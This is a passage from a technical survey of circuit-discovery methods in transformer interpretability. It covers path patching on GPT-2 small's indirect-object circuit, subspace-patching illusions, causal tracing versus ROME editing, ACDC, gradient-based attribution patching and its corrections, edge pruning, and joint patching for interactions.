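The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary". Their values seemed to be plain copies of the names. The key at "Mary" could hardly contain information about which name to choose, because "Mary" comes before "John" is repeated. That left the queries at "to". Patching the paths from earlier heads to these queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called the S-inhibition heads. When all four carried information from the altered sentence, the name movers shifted some of their attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads themselves attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

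Their output could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first stood. To distinguish the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from specially constructed sentences. Swapping the order of the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name unchanged. Using new names in the same arrangement leaves the position signal intact but makes the name signal irrelevant. The resulting logit differences were:

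| Signal about the repeated name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer the wrong name, while reversing the name signal alone only halved its preference for the right one. The sum $2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$ fits the table fairly well, where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. In this fit, the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

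The S-inhibition heads never attend directly to the first "John", so another component must supply its position. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" revealed four more heads. Two of them, the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after it, as induction heads do. These four heads supply the position signal and very little of the name signal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the positions differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

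Patching the paths to the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John" showed that these heads rely on two earlier heads, 4.11 and 2.2, which attend mainly to the previous token. A similar search through the keys of the S-inhibition heads added three heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is less clear-cut. Removing the name movers and repeating the first step revealed eight backup name movers, which bring the circuit to 26 heads.

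The trace shows a chain of influence that ordinary patching of whole heads doesn't. Zhang and Nanda detected only part of the circuit in their single-head experiments, and they conclude that finding the rest required both path patching and manual inspection. But with manual inspection, the result depends on which input the researchers choose to follow at each step and where they decide to stop.

Path patching also takes a lot of compute, because every new group of receivers requires another pass over all the earlier heads. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Accelerated Path Patching, which reduces the computation by discarding unpromising heads first. It scores each head by the size of its weights multiplied by the difference between its activations on clean and corrupted prompts. Heads that respond similarly to both prompts get low scores. Some of those heads are still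 necessary, so the method also keeps the ones that rank highly under a standard pruning score, which ignores the difference between prompts. An automated version of path patching then searches the remaining heads.

Across five tasks and four models, the first stage removed 56% of the heads on average, and computation fell by 60% to 93%. The resulting circuits were somewhat worse, reproducing an average of 70% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 76% for circuits from the full search. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the fast method recovered 18 of the 21 heads that the full search found and added one other, but its circuit reproduced only 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full search. In GPT-2 large, it recovered fewer than half of the heads. The fast method is therefore most useful for a first look at a large model, as are the gradient estimates that approximate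 many patches at once.

### Patching a direction inside a component

A head or MLP layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch single directions in its activations. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are a component's activations on the source prompt and on the prompt being patched, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{v}$$

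This replaces the part of $\mathbf{b}$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that patching along such a direction can change the answer even if the network does not otherwise use that direction.

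They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant* because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to have transferred the input, yet the third unit still has the value 1. Because the direction combines the first two units, the difference in the disconnected unit between the two inputs changes the dormant unit, which then changes the output through a path the network never uses on real inputs.

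This can happen in MLP layers because many dimensions of their activations don't affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each layer converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 such dimensions. Makelov and colleagues searched for the IOI position signal in the MLP layer right after the last S-inhibition heads, which has no significant role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They patched between sentences with the first two names in opposite orders and measured how far the logit difference fell. A 100% reduction means that the two names' logits are equal on average.

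| Patched at the final word, layer 8 | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model keep its answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream, where the S-inhibition heads write their signal, still had an effect of 127.5% under the corresponding test.

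Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the test would also reject faithful directions. In the three-unit network, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ isolates the third unit, which does carry the input. Part of this direction does not affect the output, because its changes to $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

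This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for the patch requires, it brings the output all the way to 5. But rescaling doesn't make the test any better at detecting the problem here, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also reduces to that one and passes. The toy network shows how a dormant route can become active, but it is too small to validate the test for finding one. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the axes of its hidden space would make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

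The second objection concerns the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues think a direction that flips 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and they attribute the 46.7% reduction to the metric. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often divide a signal between several components, and that three shifts of this size would change the answer. The two figures are compatible, since halving a strong preference for one answer rarely reverses it. In their own replication, Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream at layer 8 and hardly any in the MLP layer. The two sides therefore agree on where the signal is but disagree about what to call a patch that works elsewhere. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply by Wu and colleagues, also co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

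Comparing the result with a swap of the whole component is the more useful check. If swapping all of an MLP layer's activations does nothing, but swapping one direction has a large effect, it is doubtful that the direction holds the information. Wu and colleagues also propose training the direction on many examples and testing it on others. They criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

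### Tracing facts and editing them

If patching shows where a network stores a fact, changing the network there should change the fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced facts by adding noise to the subject of a sentence and restoring clean activations one region at a time, a procedure they called *causal tracing*. In one example, noise reduced the probability the model gave "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 92.3% to 0.1%. A region's tracing effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer. On average, the effects were largest in early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. This result guided the choice of layer for ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP layer.

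The tracing results are sensitive to the method. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise and restored several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Patching one layer at a time produced only a weak peak. The layers in a window may contribute jointly to the answer, so a peak measures the effect of the whole window rather than that of the layer at its centre.

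In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly and used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the tracing effect and success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

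The relation is weak partly because ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods and measures of success, such as whether an edit carries over to paraphrases. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noised subject, which is the task most similar to tracing. Even then, tracing explained at most 3.2% of additional variance.

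Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show which activations carry the fact in a normal run, but not which weights can change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that a patch along one direction corresponds approximately to an edit like ROME's, so an edit can also work by opening a dormant route through an MLP layer that never held the fact. On either account, changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't confirm that the layer stored the original answer, although many earlier studies had used successful edits to validate their localisations.

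## Scanning a whole network: automated search and gradient estimates

Checking every connection in a network, rather than only the promising ones, takes one forward pass per connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, and each prompt pair needs its own set of passes. Patching individual neurons takes far more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching them one at a time would take a pass for each.

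### Pruning connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that several teams had found circuits by the same routine. They automated its slowest part, the long series of patching experiments. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole network and removes connections, working backwards from the output:

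1. The researcher chooses the components, a set of clean prompts with corrupted counterparts, and a threshold $\tau$. A run on the corrupted prompts supplies the replacement activations.
2. ACDC goes to the last component it has not yet visited and picks one of the connections leading into it.
3. It replaces what flows along that connection with the corrupted activation and measures the KL divergence between the full network's predictions and those of the reduced network.
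4. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it restores the connection.
5. After testing every connection into that component, it moves on to the next one.

The connections that survive form the circuit, and a lower threshold leaves a larger one.

One test used a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand, with which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, all in the hand-found circuit, and recovered all five types of component. On the IOI task, it could produce a circuit containing only heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. But it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small, because those heads lower the logit difference and the search is designed to keep it high.

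ACDC tests each connection after removing those it has already found unnecessary, so the result depends on the order of testing. If two connections are redundant, like the inputs of an OR gate, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, which the network now needs. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their tasks.

The metric and the replacement values matter more. The comparison uses a score that is 1 for perfect agreement with the hand-found connections and 0.5 for guessing. On the IOI task, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and corrupted activations. It scored 0.59 when the search used the logit difference, and 0.54 when it used KL divergence but replaced activations with zeros. But on two tiny networks built to run a known program, replacing activations with zeros recovered the circuit perfectly, and using corrupted activations did poorly.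 No single setting was best everywhere, and someone studying a new behaviour has no hand-found circuit to tune against.

### A gradient in place of a patch

ACDC still needs a forward pass for every connection. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating all the patches at once from a gradient. Let $f(a)$ be the metric on the clean prompt as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the computation free to respond, and let $a'$ be the component's activation on the corrupted prompt. Activation patching measures $f(a') - f(a)$. If the two activations are close, the first term of a Taylor expansion approximates this difference:

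$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla f(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(a)$ contains the slope of the metric along each coordinate of the activation. Suppose a component outputs $(2, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(1, 3)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$. Patching in the corrupted output changes the activation by $(-1, 2)$, so the metric should change by about $(-1)(0.5) + (2)(-0.2) = -0.9$.

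*Attribution patching* gets the activations of every component from one forward pass on each of the two prompts, and all the gradients from one backward pass. It therefore takes almost the same amount of compute for a million components as for one. In GPT-2 XL, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching needs the equivalent of four, or 30,000 times less compute. The estimates are also additive, so the score of an MLP layer is the sum of the scores of its neurons, and the score of a head is the sum of its scores at each position.

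The same calculation works for connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. This version, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (x_u' - x_u)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}$$

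Here $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, and $x_v$ is the receiver's input. The formula works because the sender's output is one of the terms summed to form the receiver's input.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were close to real patching for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Replacing the residual stream is a large change, and a linear approximation is only reliable for small ones. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the token vectors. There are a limited number of these vectors, so the points between them may mean little.

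The linearity of gradient estimates may even help with redundancy. Nanda expects the gradient to flag a head even if backup heads mask its effect in real patching, because the backups compensate in a strongly nonlinear way and offset the loss only when the activation is fully swapped.

### Saturation and cancellation

Attribution patching uses the slope at the clean activation, so it fails if the slope changes a lot between there and the corrupted activation. Softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights, causes the most trouble because it is almost flat once a head puts nearly all its attention on one position.

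Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. Its weight on the first is $w = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the first position's score minus the second's, and the metric is $4w$. On the clean prompt, $s$ is 8 and $w$ is 0.9997. Swapping in the query from the corrupted prompt lowers $s$ to 0 and $w$ to 0.5, so the true effect on the metric is $4 \times (0.5 - 0.9997) = -2.00$. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect from the slope of $w$ at $s = 8$, which is only 0.000335. Its estimate is $4 \times 0.000335 \times (0-8) = -0.01$, almost 200 times too small. This makes the query look irrelevant, even though patching it halves the metric.

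The estimate can also be too large. If $s$ is 0 on the clean prompt and $-8$ on the corrupted one, the true effect is again $-2.00$, but the slope at 0 is 0.25 and the estimate is $-8$. Kramár and colleagues consider overestimates much less serious than underestimates. They use attribution patching to rank components, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones. This second step reveals any that don't matter, but it never tests components with very low estimates.

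They also identify cancellation as a second way to miss a component. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to the metric directly and removes 4.8 through later components, for a total effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect part is 4% too large, the estimated total is 0.008 instead of 0.2. Self-repair produces this combination of a direct contribution and an opposing response.

### Repairing the estimate

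Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects each failure separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly with the corrupted value in place, and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the two-position example, the weight changes by $-0.4997$ and the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate is $-2.00$. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that plain attribution patching missed were queries and keys, and this correction recovered most of them.

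To handle cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. An indirect effect that passes through the blocked layer can no longer cancel the direct effect. Of three neurons that stood out among those this step recovered in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so it must have been missed for another reason, such as two indirect effects cancelling each other. The step helps less over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

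AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also check the ones it ranks low. They patch random subsets of these together and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. They use the differences to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on any effect AtP\* has missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, which is least likely to hold where there are backup components.

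Another repair replaces the single slope with an average. *Integrated gradients* measures the gradient at several points on a straight line between the corrupted and the clean activation. For connections this gives EAP-IG:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (x_u' - x_u)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{x_v' + \frac{k}{K}(x_v - x_v')}$$

Each of the $K$ steps needs its own backward pass. In the two-position example, the points near $s = 0$, where the curve is steep, restore most of the missing effect. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their library, which also includes EAP-GP. EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the network's outputs. It takes about twice as much computation and can help where the straight line crosses flat regions.

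Relevance patching (RelP, 2025) multiplies the difference in activations by coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique that passes a prediction backwards through the network with a separate rule for each type of layer. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) mention RelP among the methods that make the resulting circuits more faithful.

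Their own remedy adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$,

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) \approx \delta\cdot\nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Building this matrix would be expensive, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$. Differentiating $\nabla f \cdot \delta$ once more gives this product in one additional backward pass.

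Zhang and Wang found that the error in gradient estimates comes mostly from the network after the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path to the output. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse, with errors above 750%.

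A second-order expansion is still local, however. In the two-position example, both the slope and the curvature are tiny at $s = 8$, so the added term barely helps. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the swap into equal steps and recalculates both terms at the start of each. The estimates for the example are:

| Method | Backward passes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | none | −2.00 |
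| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.01 |
| AtP\*, query correction | 1 | −2.00 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | −1.60 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | 2 | −0.05 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | 10 | −1.90 |

AtP\* is exact here only because the metric is linear in the attention weight, and that is rarely the case in a deep network. Integrated gradients would also reach −2.00 if it sampled the middle of each step instead of the end, so the gap between it and the five-step correction means little.

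In real models, Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, 1 step | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
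| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |

A five-step correction nearly eliminates the error on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, where the swap changes the activations by an unusually large amount, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. Factual recall, where the prompts replace one token with a random one, remains difficult for every method. The five-step correction still leaves errors of 32% to 64% across five models. Estimates this rough can suggest which components to patch but can't replace patching.

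The correction also changes which heads enter a circuit. Head 4.11, one of the IOI heads that attend to the previous token, has the seventh-largest true effect in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching underestimates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, while the one-step correction moves the head up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang identify untrustworthy estimates by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio near 1 means the omitted curvature could be as large as the estimate. The ratio is 1.32 for head 4.11 and 4 in the two-position example. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

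They suggest correcting only the flagged components, and report that on the IOI task this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But the ratio contains the second-order term, so calculating it for a component also gives the one-step correction. Flagging therefore saves work only if the multi-step version follows. Guided-AP, which needs less computation, patches a few components exactly and learns from them how to correct the other estimates.

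### Learning which connections to keep

Gradient estimates score each connection separately, so they can undervalue connections that only matter together. *Edge Pruning* (2024) considers all the connections at once. It gives each one a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two activations accordingly:

$$\tilde{x} = z\,x_{\text{clean}} + (1-z)\,x_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers, which form a *mask*, while the network's weights stay fixed. The optimisation penalises differences from the full network's output, while a constraint pushes most of the numbers towards 0. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 then gives a circuit. The same method can be applied to individual weights instead of connections.

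Learning the mask takes much longer than a few backward passes. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, therefore use EAP to discard connections that are clearly unimportant, with a lenient threshold, and run Edge Pruning on the rest. They compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with each circuit leaving out about 94% of the connections:

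| Method | Accuracy against the hand-found circuit | Logit difference | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and loses little accuracy. It differs most clearly from EAP on the S-inhibition heads. The hybrid kept all four, while EAP alone gave them low scores and dropped some at this level of sparsity, possibly because their effect on the answer is indirect. EAP still came within about 10% of the other methods' logit difference, and it ran in a few seconds. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model.

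*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) finds masks without gradients, using an evolutionary search that samples many masks and then samples new ones with the characteristics of the best. Each mask's score is the size of the circuit plus a penalty if performance falls below a chosen level. The search changes all the components together, so it avoids ACDC's dependence on order. It found 28 circuits in a transformer that writes equations to fit numerical data. The search needs many forward passes, and it covers heads and MLP layers, which are far fewer than the connections between them.

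### Searching without a corrupted prompt

All the methods so far compare or mix two activations. A matched corrupted prompt may be hard to write for a behaviour that researchers know only from ordinary examples. Seth and colleagues' library includes two methods that need only clean prompts. IBCircuit learns a mask that balances performance on the task against how much information the mask lets through. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both forward through the network, without using gradients.

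Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use agreement between paraphrases instead of the contrast between prompts. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the *weights*, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the answer. They took 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and averaged the gradients over the paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording.

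For each layer, they then collected the attention heads' gradients from all 100 examples in a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation. They did the same for the MLP weights. They kept enough directions to cover 95% of the total squared singular values. To score each head, they multiplied its share of those directions, adjusted for the head's size, by a measure of how consistently the layer's gradients pointed the same way across examples.

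On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Zhang and colleagues compared rankings on other tasks by patching the top heads and measuring how much of the behaviour depended on them. Their method did about as well as the EAP family or better. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients was little better than chance, so the decomposition accounts for the improvement. The method still needs a wrong answer to define its loss, and the tests used corrupted prompts even though the search didn't. The models were small, with at most 162 million parameters.

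The gradients can also be used to compare tasks. Among the twelve tasks compared, the heads important to most of them were in the first three layers. Six of the seven heads that the method identified as specific to IOI were in the known IOI circuit.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looks for a different signal, the variety in a head's output while the network is still learning. At each saved stage of training, Xu collects a head's outputs over a batch of texts in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ and calculates

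$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

This *participation ratio* is the effective number of directions in which the outputs vary. It is 1 if the outputs all lie along one line, and 10 if they spread equally over ten directions. Adding up the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1 during training identifies heads whose output has depended on the text for a long time.

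The ratio doesn't show what a head does, so Xu screens all the heads for an attention pattern that fits the task. To count as an induction head, a head must give the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token at least 50 times the attention it would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Finally, Xu ablates the selected heads and compares the damage with the damage from ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

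In one 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, ablating four heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Ablating four other heads in the same layer had no effect. Five more training runs, each from new random starting weights, produced circuits with different heads. Xu also reports induction circuits of three to six heads in every larger model tested. The evidence is weaker for the three largest, which continued the artificial test sequences correctly only 1% to 5% of the time before any ablation.

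This procedure depends on knowing in advance which attention pattern to look for. In models with about a billion parameters, the participation ratio alone mostly selected general-purpose heads in the first two layers. The method can find induction heads in a new model, but it would miss a circuit whose attention pattern nobody has thought of. It also requires copies of the model saved during training, which many developers don't release.

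### Heads, neurons or learned features

A network's architecture defines its heads and neurons, but each one does not necessarily carry a single meaningful signal. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and one signal can be spread over many neurons. A circuit of neurons may therefore reproduce a behaviour without making it easier to understand.

Researchers therefore also build circuits from learned *features*, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), applies attribution patching and integrated gradients to these features. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct remains in the graph as an error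 term. Because dictionaries are large, estimates that take little compute are particularly useful. However, Zhang and Wang note that the autoencoder adds its own nonlinearity, and they did not measure how this affects the estimates.

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* (2025) avoid much of the approximation by changing the network. They replace the MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the method also fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. Each feature then affects another's input linearly, so the strength of an edge is exactly the sending feature's activation times a fixed weight.

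The resulting graph describes a substitute network's behavior on one prompt, so researchers have to test it by intervening in the original network. Fixing the attention weights also leaves out how the network computed them. In the IOI circuit, this would hide the step in which the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention.

Labelling features by the texts that activate them can also give the same label to features with different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary experiments that illustrate this. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two features in its middle layers activated, and both seemed to represent "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to feed later features that produce hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for green's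 hex value, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

The team tested whether a feature's connections to later features could predict such differences. They ranked the connections by weight, adjusted for how often the two features are active together. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 which feature in each of ten groups of three to five similar-looking features would change the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and random guessing would average 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 from the texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes barely helped (0.446), while adding the connected later features instead improved the score to 0.381. All three kinds of information together gave 0.355, so identifying the feature that matters still requires an intervention, even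 when the connections are known.

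## Changing two components at once to detect interactions

Patching one component measures its effect when no other component is patched. Adding up these effects, or using one to predict what happens after a change elsewhere in the circuit, assumes that a component's effect stays the same when another component changes. This assumption can fail even though component outputs add in the residual stream. A later component may use the earlier one's output as input, so changing the earlier one also changes what the later one writes. The layers that read the sum are also nonlinear, so the effect of adding one vector depends on what else is in the stream.

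### The four-point contrast

Testing the assumption takes *joint patching*, which replaces the outputs of two components in the same run. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when component A outputs $u$ and component B outputs $v$. A 0 in either place means the component's clean output, not a vector of zeros. Four runs give the *four-point contrast*:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

The first two terms give B's effect when A has changed, and the last two subtract B's effect when A is clean. If $T$ is zero, B's effect carries over. Three made-up pairs show the possibilities:

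| Pair | Y(0,0) | Y(u,0) | Y(0,v) | Y(u,v) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 0 |
| Redundant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 − 3 − 3 + 3 = −3 |
| Both needed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 3 = 3 |

In the additive pair, changing B lowers performance by 1 whether or not A is changed. In the redundant pair, changing either component alone has no effect, so patching them one at a time would miss both, but changing them together lowers performance by 3. In the last pair, the first change causes the full drop and the second adds nothing. The last two rows are the OR and AND gates of activation patching. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the "ADDER" gate, and patching in either direction can find its inputs.

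*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the two directions of patching is a four-point contrast. The second "component" in this contrast is everything in the network that bypasses the first. For name mover 9.9 in the IOI circuit, restoring the head in a corrupted run adds 2.58 logits, while corrupting it in a clean run removes only 0.29. The interaction is the difference, −2.28.

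They also show that the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the component, the size of the change in the bypass, and the curvature of the later computation. Closely matched prompts therefore keep the interaction small. On subject-verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, the two directions rank GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). On IOI with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. But a small interaction can also mean that the prompts hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, all four induction heads drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads.

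### The states that single patches miss

Patching one component at a time doesn't provide two of the runs the contrast needs, $Y(u,v)$ and $Y(u,0)$. The first is the joint run, with both components patched. The second is missing because patching an upstream component A normally causes B to recompute, so B no longer has its clean output. Getting $Y(u,0)$ requires holding B at its clean output while A changes, which is called *clamping*.

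Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this leaves undetermined. They summarise each component's output by one number, $a$ for A and $b$ for B. In the simplest case, B's output depends on A's along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. Patching A moves the pair along this line. Patching B leaves $a$ at its clean value $a_0$ and moves the pair along a second line. However many prompts the experimenter uses, the network only visits these two lines, and the expression

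$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both of them.

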